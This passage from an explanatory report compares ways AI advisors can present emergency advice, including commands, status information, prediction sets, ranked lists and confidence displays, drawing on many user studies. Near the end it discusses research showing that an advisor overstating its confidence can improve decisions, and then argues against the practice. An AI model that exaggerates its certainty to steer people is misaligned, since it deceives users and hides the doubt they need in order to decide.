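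Neither group treated these men differently without advice, but both did when given the biased recommendations. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. At that ratio, clinicians who would call the police for 20 percent of white men would do so for about 28 percent of African-American men. The ratio for lay people was almost the same, at 1.55. When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence, the disparities disappeared in both groups.

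Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, reports Adam's explanation that a flag leaves room for a participant's own interpretation. Another possibility is that lay people resisted the bad flags because they took little notice of any flags. When the model was unbiased, its recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that lay people would do so, while its flag had no statistically significant effect. Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model but not to those from the biased one, which suggests some judgement, although the two estimates are imprecise enough to overlap.

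This experiment provides little evidence about rushed decisions, because Adam and colleagues describe no time limit and excluded anyone who finished the whole survey in under five minutes. A person with ten seconds may not have time to exercise the judgment that a flag leaves to them. The researchers also had no correct answer for each call, so they could measure unequal treatment but not which wording led to better decisions overall.

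In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers to judge 12 cases under a time limit. The cases were based on real injured children. A voice reported each case over about a minute and a half, and participants had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended whether the child needed blood, brain surgery or other urgent procedures. In some cases, they had no help. In others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In a third set, the same display also gave recommendations after the report ended, and one in four of these was wrong.

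| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Display alone, against no help | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Display with recommendations, against no help | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Display with recommendations, against display alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. The difference between recommendations and information alone, in the last row, could still be due to chance, so these results don't prove that recommendations work better. Participants with recommendations also had all the information.

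The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations led people to replace a wrong answer with a right one only 15 times. Among final answers chosen while the voice was still reporting, 64 percent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent in the cases with the display alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64 percent figure excludes early mistakes that people later corrected, which raises it slightly, but there were too few of these to explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent benefit of the recommendations must therefore come from something else, such as chance or an easier mix of cases.

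Wrong recommendations did little damage. In 71 decisions, one appeared while the participant was still working, and only two of those decisions ended with a switch to the wrong answer. Most participants had already made up their minds. Twelve of the 35 said they ignored the recommendations. An emergency physician found even a wrong one useful "because it forces me to stop and think". A junior surgeon worried about being "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming that its training reflected the best standard of care.

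### Support without a recommendation

Some researchers think that designers should not assume an advisor's output should be a recommendation. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that a recommendation adds to people's work, because they must review a conclusion they had no part in reaching as well as decide what to do. Zhang calls this kind of review backward reasoning, because the person starts from an answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. In forward reasoning, the person starts from the facts and works towards an answer, and an advisor can help at each step.

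An AI's suggestion is hardest to review when people most need help. Zhang tested this with 200 people who guessed someone's profession from a short biography, using an AI's suggestion and an explanation of it. The explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in easy cases but became less useful as cases got harder. Someone who has no idea of the answer has nothing to compare the suggestion with.

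Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed "evaluative AI" as an alternative. The advisor helps a person come up with possible explanations or actions and test them against the evidence, but the person chooses. For the overheating reactor, it might display: "Pump failure: temperature rising, pump drawing little current. Faulty sensor: coolant flow normal, second thermometer steady." The operator can see what supports each explanation and may notice that one reading is out of date.

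This takes longer to read than "Quench the reactor now", and when Zhang wrote, no working system or experiment supported Miller's proposal. Some evidence suggests that hurried experts want something simpler. Mastrianni and colleagues drew on Miller when they sketched their display, and one version separated the evidence for a treatment from the evidence against it. Several of the physicians they interviewed preferred versions that highlighted what was abnormal and what had changed. In the Navy's TADMUS project, officers also used the panel of evidence for and against a threat less than the parts they could read at a glance.

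Zhang's own proposal, continuous support, is meant to avoid this problem by starting before the emergency. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport when an engine failed, when a passenger had a heart attack and when their destination closed. All of them had a table of nearby airports with details such as weather and runway length. One group of eight had only this table. A second also received recommended airports once the emergency began. A third saw coloured hints about possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, and a fourth had both the hints and the recommendations.

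In the last scenario, the system recommended Hanover without considering traffic, although other flights to the closed airport were also diverting there. The recommendation looked sensible, but the researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what the table showed.

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
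| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant, so the study can't establish that hints are safer than recommendations. But it shows how a recommendation can hide a gap in the advisor's information. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and started from their own ideas.

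The hints misled pilots too. They showed slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, which was a good airport to choose. Pilots who saw only the table dismissed the wet runway in a few words, but those who saw it in red found it hard to ignore, even when they judged it harmless. One pilot, who had looked at Hanover partly because of the red, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." Status information can influence a decision without recommending an action, because someone has chosen what to show and what to colour.

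*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, makes the same point about values. It holds that a system must presuppose judgements about what matters in order to recommend an action, and that a system which describes the situation leaves more of those judgements to the person but still isn't neutral. "Quench the reactor" assumes that preventing a release of vapour is worth a ruined batch. "The relief valve opens at 165" lets the operator weigh the release against the batch, but still draws attention to the valve and away from the batch.

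In the engine failure, all three kinds of AI support made pilots about 85 to 119 seconds faster than the table alone. But pilots with recommendations were no faster than pilots with hints, because they had to check the airport they were given. In the heart attack, the most urgent scenario, pilots with both hints and recommendations were about 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though this was only marginally significant. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

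The scenario with misleading advice had no time pressure, and in the urgent one nearly every pilot chose Casablanca with or without help. Zhang, Feger and colleagues therefore didn't test whether hints protect a hurried pilot from bad advice. Their results also depend on pilots having quiet time beforehand to look at the hints, which a trauma team meeting an unexpected patient doesn't have.

### How reliable a command has to be

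These results fit together better if we separate how often an advisor is right from what happens when it is right or wrong. The advice is right with probability p, and we measure every outcome against the unaided baseline, so silence scores 0. In an invented example, a command gains 10 points when it is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, while status information gains 6 when it is right and loses 9 when it is wrong. Status information gains less because people sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts, and it loses less because they sometimes notice that a report is false. These figures are averages over everything people do with the advice, including ignoring it.

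The expected values are:

status information = 6p − 9(1 − p) = 15p − 9

command = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Status information is better than silence when 15p is greater than 9, so p must be above 60 percent. The command is better than silence when p is above 80 percent. The command and status information have equal value when 35p = 31, so the command is the better of the two when p is above about 89 percent.

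| Advice is right | Status information | Command | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 | −15 | Silence |
| 70% | 1.5 | −5 | Status information |
| 85% | 3.75 | 2.5 | Status information |
| 90% | 4.5 | 5 | Command |
| 99% | 5.85 | 9.5 | Command |

At 85 percent, the command is better than silence but worse than a description. A designer who compared it only with silence would adopt it and overlook the description.

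The same steps work for any numbers. Write D for the extra loss from a wrong command compared with wrong status information, and B for the extra gain from a right one. If both are positive, the command is better than status information when

p > D / (D + B)

Here D is 31 and B is 4, so the command has to be right 31/35 of the time, or about 89 percent. If a wrong command lost 400 points instead of 40, D would be 391 and the command would have to be right about 99 percent of the time. Sarter and Schroeder's demand for perfect reliability is nearly right for mistakes of that size but far too strict for smaller ones.

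Suppose the command is instead a holding action, such as stopping the reactor's feed, and loses only 12 points when it is wrong. Giving it is then better than silence when its reliability is above about 55 percent, and better than giving status information at every level of reliability where either is worth giving. The instructions for chest compressions work in much the same way, as do many of the Leipzig prompts, where a mistake often meant a needless neck collar or a question about tetanus. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, recommendations that were right only 75 percent of the time did no visible harm because almost nobody switched to a wrong one.

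Time pressure also changes the numbers. If a hurried person can use only a third of the status information, it might gain 2 points when right and lose 3 when wrong. The command then becomes the better choice at about 82 percent reliability instead of 89. But a false fact may mislead someone faster than a true one helps. If status information gains only 2 points when right and still loses 9 when wrong, it is never the best choice. In that case, the advisor should stay silent below 80 percent reliability and give the command above it.

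The comparison so far uses the same p for both forms, which overstates the value of the command. A command can be wrong because the advisor has misread the situation or because it has chosen the wrong response. If the advisor gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the other, its status information is right 95 percent of the time but its commands only about 90 percent. On the original numbers, status information is then worth 5.25 points and the command about 5.1. An advisor that looks reliable enough to give commands may fall just short once its designers count both steps.

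An average can also hide the most important cases. Suppose an advisor is right in 98 percent of ordinary emergencies and 75 percent of unusual ones, and one emergency in five is unusual. Overall it is right about 93 percent of the time, and commands look like the best choice, gaining 6.7 points on average. But in unusual emergencies, commands lose an average of 2.5 points, while status information would gain 2.25. An advisor that gave commands in ordinary emergencies and status information in unusual ones would average 7.65 points. It would have to recognise which kind of emergency it was facing, and its users would have to know that it was switching between commands and status information deliberately.

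### When to use each form

A command makes most sense when the person has no time to check it or lacks the skill to turn a description into an action. It is also better when several people must act together and choosing different actions would be dangerous. The command should be simple to carry out, and everyone who might give a conflicting order should already know which order takes precedence. How reliable the advisor must be in that kind of emergency depends on how much harm a wrong command would do.

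Status information suits a skilled person with time to use it, especially one who may know something the advisor doesn't, like the pilots who thought of the traffic at Hanover. It also makes sense when a wrong action would be disastrous and hard to undo, or when the person should judge a trade-off, such as between ruining a batch and releasing vapour. It still has to be accurate, and its designers should check what the layout and colours lead people to do.

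Many emergencies fall between these cases, and the advisor can then recommend an action and describe the situation in one sentence. "Stop the feed: 142 degrees and rising" takes perhaps a second longer to hear than the command alone. An operator who has just read 120 on a second thermometer learns what the advice is based on and has a reason to question it, while a newcomer who doesn't know what the number means can still stop the feed.

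## Ranking or narrowing the options

An advisor that isn't reliable enough to recommend one action can offer several and let the person choose. A list can include an action the person wouldn't have thought of, such as using a rope, which the fire commander at the overpass never considered. But a list takes longer to read than a single recommendation, and the person has to compare the options, which experts rarely do when deciding quickly. Someone running out of time may simply take the first option.

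A fixed-length list also takes as long to read when the advisor is nearly certain as when it has no idea. A prediction set avoids this by getting longer only when the advisor is less sure.

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a short list of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with almost any model that rates the possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

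Designers start with calibration data, which are past cases with known answers that the model didn't learn from. They give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely. Next they choose α, the share of cases in which they will accept a list without the right answer. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take as their threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is:

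P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the chemical plant has records of 19 past alarms with known causes, and its designers choose an α of 0.1. The threshold is the 18th lowest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If that score is 0.80, the list will include every cause the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

| Failed pump | Faulty sensor | Blocked pipe | Contaminated feed | What the operator sees |
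|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Failed pump |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Failed pump or faulty sensor |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | All four causes |

The length of the list shows how uncertain the model is. The list in the last row gives the operator almost no information, so the advisor would do better to suggest a holding action.

The guarantee works because the score of a new alarm of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted. The list leaves out the right cause only if the new score is one of the two highest, which happens in 2 cases out of 20. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

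But the guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the calibration cases, and an unprecedented emergency doesn't. The guarantee is also only an average, so lists can meet it overall and still often omit the right cause in unusual emergencies. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the cases that produce long lists, where people most need help.

A list of causes can also be longer than the decision requires. If a failed pump and a blocked pipe both call for stopping the feed, the operator doesn't need to know which it is, and the advisor can say "Stop the feed."

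### Whether people choose better with a list

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets with 450 people recruited online. Participants named objects in photographs, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items depending on the task.

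On all three tasks, people with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with lists of three. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer. In a follow-up test with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.8 items instead of 2.5, accuracy in the emotion task fell to 56.9 percent, mainly because fewer sets had a single item. Much of the benefit therefore came from sets that effectively recommended one answer.

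Prediction sets therefore need to be compared with plain recommendations, which Cresswell and colleagues didn't do. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2 percent of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with any of the lists. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) made the comparison in a large online experiment. On easy images, prediction sets were no better than a single answer and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

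The accuracy gains and response times are weak evidence about emergencies because Cresswell and colleagues set no time limit for answers, although the photographs of objects appeared for only 0.22 seconds. Prediction sets made people significantly faster in only one of the three tasks. The researchers suggest that reading and thinking about a set could take more time than the set saved.

### Having to choose from the list

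In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people could ignore the list and choose something else. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compares that freedom with a requirement to choose from the list. In its experiment, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers identifying the subjects of distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the AI model 84.8 percent. Participants who had to choose from the list were consistently more accurate than those who could select "Other" and give a different answer, across the useful range of settings. The paper reports no time limit.

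The obvious objection to forcing people to choose from a list is that they can't give the right answer when the list omits it, even if they would have known it at once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reply that people free to leave the list don't use that freedom well enough. They gave the right answer when the list omitted it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list included the right one. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for forcing people, because some of those wrong answers may also have been on the list, and a forced choice wouldn't have prevented them. The difference in accuracy is better evidence for a forced choice.

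The strength of the reply depends on how often the list contains the right answer. Suppose it does in 95 percent of cases, and people who are free to leave the list find the right answer in 40 percent of the rest. This adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 points to their accuracy. But if the same freedom also leads them to reject some good lists, their success when the right answer is listed might fall from 90 to 87 percent. That subtracts 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points, so forcing them to use the list is slightly better. In an unusual emergency where the list contains the right answer only 70 percent of the time, the freedom to leave it would add 12 points and subtract 2.1, so forcing people to use the list would lower their accuracy by 9.9 points.

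Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) accept that forced lists have this drawback and try to limit it in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They count a case as harm if a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the list. In their data, every setting that narrowed the choice caused some harm. There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy, so limiting harm to 1 percent of cases ruled out the settings that gave the highest accuracy.

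Designers can estimate this harm without exposing anyone to it by recording what people decide alone and checking how often the list would have left out their correct answer. If this happens in k of n recorded cases, designers can use the list only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than their chosen limit. For example, 5 such cases in 199 give 6/200, or 3 percent, which meets a limit of 5 percent but not 1 percent. The method assumes that removing wrong answers from a list never makes someone miss the right one, which nobody can fully verify. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the recorded cases must resemble the emergencies in which people will use the list.

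Forcing the person to choose from a list also takes part of the decision away from them. In an emergency, it seems safer for the advisor to show a short list but let the person take an action outside it in one step. This gives up some accuracy in familiar cases so that the person can still contribute in unfamiliar ones.

### Narrowing the actions in a wildfire game

Most emergencies require a series of actions, each of which changes the situation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested forced lists in a game that works this way. In the study, 1,600 people recruited online played a total of 16,000 games, each set in a forest of 100 tiles with a spreading fire. At each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the system blocked the tiles it rated as poor choices.

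An AI trained on the game rated every possible action, and the researchers scaled these ratings from 0 to 1. The system allowed roughly those actions rated within a chosen distance of the best one. At a distance of 0, players had no choice, while at 1 they could choose any burning tile. They did best at a distance of about 0.1.

At the best setting, players using the list did 29.65 percent better than people playing without help, measured by how few tiles caught fire, and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone. The gain over unaided players shows that the list prevented many bad moves. The gain over the AI suggests that the players' choices added something, but this is less certain because the researchers tried more than 40 settings and reported the gain at the best one.

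Straitouri and colleagues call it a toy game and report no time limit. The game's fires also followed the same rules as the fires the AI was trained on. A real fire commander might know that a road is blocked or that people are trapped in a building, and a system without that information could exclude the best action.

### Thousands of battle plans

The US Air Force has tested AI-generated options in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, used software that generated plans for dealing with a military problem.

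The U.S. Air Force reported that in the second experiment, in summer 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force judged the software about as accurate as people. It also said that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

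Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software made plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans wouldn't have worked. Officers were less satisfied with the quality of the plans, and Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

The number of plans makes that difficult. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to check the plans for one problem. If 70 percent of the plans were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unworkable. The manager could check only a few, and the software would have to select them. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, as saying that the next experiment would help show the risks, gains and losses of each plan. That would make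 a few plans easier to compare.

The third experiment had better results. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were workable. The software was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were workable. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning plans based on invented information. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, had doubted that AI could help with such nuanced work, but in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* she called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

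The 97 percent applies only to the best system, and a workable plan isn't necessarily a good one. The published figures also don't show whether battle managers made better decisions with the software. Still, people scored 48 percent, which suggests that an advisor could help a good deal by offering two or three workable plans within a minute.

The Air Force continued this work in 2026. It ran an experiment called MASH with the Space Force, and by September it had held another DASH experiment. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes MASH.

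### The pull of the first item

When a list is too long to read, its order can matter more than its contents. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange switched from ordering equally scored answers by age to ordering them randomly. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to measure the effect of position. Users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers.

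People don't always favor the first option they see. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with randomly ordered options chose the first one 20.9 percent of the time, slightly less than the 25 percent expected by chance. But they had only a few options to read and no reason to think the first was the best. An advisor's ranked list gives people that reason, and time pressure gives them another reason to stop reading early.

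The advisor may also favour the options it reads first. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested strongly favoured early items when choosing from 160 options. The effect is usually smaller with short lists. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models choosing among five hotels recommended the last one, on average, 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. But one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. An advisor with this bias might rank an action first because the plant's manual lists it first, and a hurried operator might then choose it because of its rank. Designers can check for this by shuffling the options they give the model and seeing whether its ranking changes.

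### When two options beat one

A second option is useful if the person can tell when it is better. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two simplified users. An expert always picks the right answer if it is on the list, so a longer list can only help. A guesser picks at random, so each extra item reduces their chance of being right.

Real people fall between these extremes. Suppose an advisor's top option is right 70 percent of the time, its second 20 percent and its third 5 percent. Suppose also that people always choose from the list, and guess when they can't recognise the right option. The table shows how often they would be right, depending on how often they can recognise it.

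| Recognise the right option | One option | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 45% | 32% |
| Half the time | 70% | 68% | 63% |
| Three quarters of the time | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Always | 70% | 90% | 95% |

Showing two options is better than showing one if people recognise the right option more than about 56 percent of the time. Adding a third helps only above about 73 percent, and even then only a little. These figures leave out reading time. For someone who recognises the right option 75 percent of the time, the second option adds about 9 points. If reading and comparing it takes five seconds, it is worth showing only when each second of delay loses less than about 1.8 points.

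Ranking the options helps people who can't tell them apart, since they can take the first one and be right 70 percent of the time instead of 45. But the tendency to take the first option harms people who would have recognised the second as the right one if they had read that far.

### A recommendation in disguise

If hurried people nearly always take the top item, a ranked list works as a recommendation, and designers should require it to be as reliable as one. They can test this in a simulator by sometimes putting a weaker option first and counting how often people choose it. A ranked list also takes longer to read than a single recommendation, and the record will show that the operator chose from three options when they had time to consider only one.

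A list can also have only one real option, as in "quench the reactor, evacuate the town or do nothing," which leaves the operator little to decide. Even when the options are all sensible, a plain ranking doesn't show whether the top one is far better than the next or about as good. Vista's chart of the value of each action did show this.

When one quick check would settle the choice, the advisor can recommend one action and state the result that would make it wrong, instead of listing options. For example, it could tell an operator, "Quench the reactor, unless the second thermometer reads normal."

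## Saying how sure the advice is

An advisor can also state how likely its advice is to be right. This helps a hurried person only if the stated confidence is accurate, quick to read and relevant to what they do next.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often its advice is right. An advisor is well calibrated at 80 percent if the advice it gives with 80 percent confidence is right four times in five. The table gives an invented record of 250 pieces of advice.

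| Stated confidence | Times given | Times right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

This advisor is well calibrated at 60 percent and overconfident above that. Its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by how often each gap occurs, is 10 points. The gap at 95 percent probably does the most harm, since people have the least reason to check advice given with that much confidence. In the earlier comparison of commands with status information, a command gained 7.5 points on average when the advisor was right 95 percent of the time. At 80 percent, the command gained nothing, while status information still gained 3 points.

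An advisor's stated confidence needs to be well calibrated, and it also needs to be higher when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The advisor in the table was right 180 times out of 250, or 72 percent. If it had stated 72 percent every time, its calibration would have been perfect, but nobody could have told which advice to doubt. Designers need to check both properties separately for rare emergencies, because routine alarms are so much more common that an overall average can hide problems in the emergencies.

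### Four ways to convey confidence

The times below assume the chemical plant operator reads about four words a second, a normal speed for an adult. Stress or a crowded screen could make these times longer.

| Form | Example | Reading time | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Pump failure, 70 percent." | 1 second | Decide whether 70 percent is enough |
| Words | "Probably pump failure." | Under 1 second | Guess what "probably" means |
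| Highlighting | A 40-word diagnosis with the doubtful words shaded | 10 seconds | Work out why those words are doubtful |
| Condition | "Pump failure, unless the second thermometer reads normal." | 2 seconds | Look at the thermometer |

An operator given a precise figure, such as 70 percent, must still judge whether it is high enough to justify quenching the reactor. Designers can calculate that threshold beforehand and have the advisor show whether the figure is above it.

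Words for probability are quick to read, but people interpret them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent describes agreeing with his colleagues to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. US intelligence agencies now assign ranges to such words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. This works only if the reader has learned the ranges before the emergency.

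A condition takes a little longer to read than a number, but it gives the operator something to check. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, describe tests that could help designers find such conditions. They ask a language model the same question repeatedly, then reword it or reorder the options. If the recommendation changes, they treat it as unsupported. If it holds, they add plausible details that narrow the situation. If the recommendation changes now, they treat its support as only conditional. For the reactor, the model might recommend quenching every time until someone adds that the second thermometer is steady. The advisor could then include that detail in its advice. The final tests check whether the recommendation holds in broader or related situations.

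Vardi and Sedoc found that their test results carried information missing from the models' stated confidence. A model can express high confidence and still reverse its recommendation when one detail changes. But the tests need many queries, so for decisions made in seconds, designers would have to run them in advance on the advisor's standard recommendations. Vardi and Sedoc compared the results with experts' categories and with how much people agreed on the answer. Those comparisons don't show whether users decide better when they hear the conditions.

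### More detail about doubt

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much detail about uncertainty helps people. They gave 192 people from outside medicine eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before they decided. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and each of the other three saw one kind:

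- **Output level:** a bar with one percentage for the whole answer.
- **Relation level:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Token level:** shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
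| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Output level | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Relation level | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Token level | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Only token-level shading significantly changed how often participants agreed with the model. With shading, they accepted 88.6 percent of its right answers, up from 82.7 percent without a display, and 57.3 percent of its wrong ones, up from 51.7 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out because half the answers were wrong. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points.

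Perhaps people agreed more when doubtful words were shaded because the unshaded words looked safer by comparison. Shading also shows how confident the model was in its choice of word, not whether the sentence is true. A model may have low confidence in choosing between "failed" and "broken" when both describe the pump correctly, and high confidence in a false reading. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

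The relation-level diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened links for about 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent without a display. They searched the web for 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. A pilot with ten seconds has no time to search the web, but an engineer in an hour-long outage could miss a mistake by not checking the logs.

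Output-level and relation-level displays also significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. That could help overconfident people. But in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who doubted their own answers switched to the system's answer far more often, whether it was right or wrong. A display meant to make people cautious about the advisor might therefore make them rely on it more, although agreement didn't rise in the two groups that saw these displays.

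Villavicencio and colleagues' displays differed in appearance, level of detail, and how the model calculated its uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The researchers left the percentages uncalibrated to reflect what current models produce. They mention no time limit, and participants took about 24 minutes on average to complete the whole study.

An advisor can also convey confidence unintentionally. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at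 telling right answers from wrong ones. In an emergency, a forty-word explanation takes about eight seconds longer to read than a ten-word one, and it may leave the person more confident than the advice warrants.

### Confidence displays in a hurry

In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants had 10 or 25 seconds to predict a student's result. When the model's advice was wrong and its confidence was low, a label showing the low confidence recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost because of the advice.

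Pilots benefited more clearly in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence in each case as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

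A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. The pilots could feel how the aircraft responded, so low confidence gave them a reason to watch for trouble and try the opposite action. Rastogi and colleagues' participants made one prediction and moved on, so a low-confidence label gave them reason to doubt the answer but didn't help them find a better one.

### Should an advisor exaggerate?

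People often give good advice too little weight, so an advisor that states its true confidence may lead to worse decisions than one that exaggerates. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted the confidence shown to people to improve their final answers. In experiments on four tasks, showing the AI as more confident than it was could make those answers more accurate, even when its original confidence was well calibrated.

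The odds formula from the discussion of anchoring shows how this can work. Suppose the plant's instruments give odds of 3 to 1 that the fault is in a sensor and not the pump, while the advisor is 80 percent sure that the pump has failed, which is odds of 4 to 1 for the pump. An operator who weighs both correctly should favour the pump by 4 to 3. But an operator with a β of 0.5 treats the advice as only 2 to 1 and favours the sensor by 3 to 2. If the advisor claimed 94 percent confidence, or about 16 to 1, the same operator would treat it as 4 to 1 and reach the correct odds of 4 to 3 for the pump.

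The case for exaggerating is that it can help the user form an accurate belief and act better. Designers already choose colours and layouts for their effect on users, and someone whose reactor is overheating presumably cares more about avoiding an accident than getting an accurate percentage.

But the adjustment works only for people who underweight the advice by the expected amount. Another operator might give the advice its full weight and have instrument evidence that favours a faulty sensor by 10 to 1. This operator would correctly favour the sensor by 10 to 4 after honest advice, but would favour the pump by 16 to 10 after exaggerated advice and might quench a healthy reactor. Haste can also change how much weight the same person gives to advice, so an adjustment based on unhurried users may be wrong in an emergency.

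Users who notice that "94 percent" advice is right only 80 percent of the time may discount it further. If their β fell to 0.25, the advisor would have to claim odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6 percent confidence, to have the same effect as before, and it would soon have no way to express real certainty.

Exaggeration also weakens the person's authority, because they still make the decision but the designer has chosen a false number to steer it. If the advisor is wrong, the person doesn't see the doubt that might have made them stop. Colleagues who later read "94 percent" in the log may also act on it, even though they don't have the bias that the exaggeration was meant to correct.

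The case against exaggerating certainty seems stronger for emergencies, mainly because an advisor can give a firm instruction without making a false claim. An emergency call handler can say "Start compressions now" when a cardiac arrest is only 60 percent likely, and would be dishonest only if they claimed to be 95 percent sure. If people give accurate figures too little weight, designers can show them how often the advisor was right when users overruled it, and let them practise with feedback.

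### The false report about a Chinese ship

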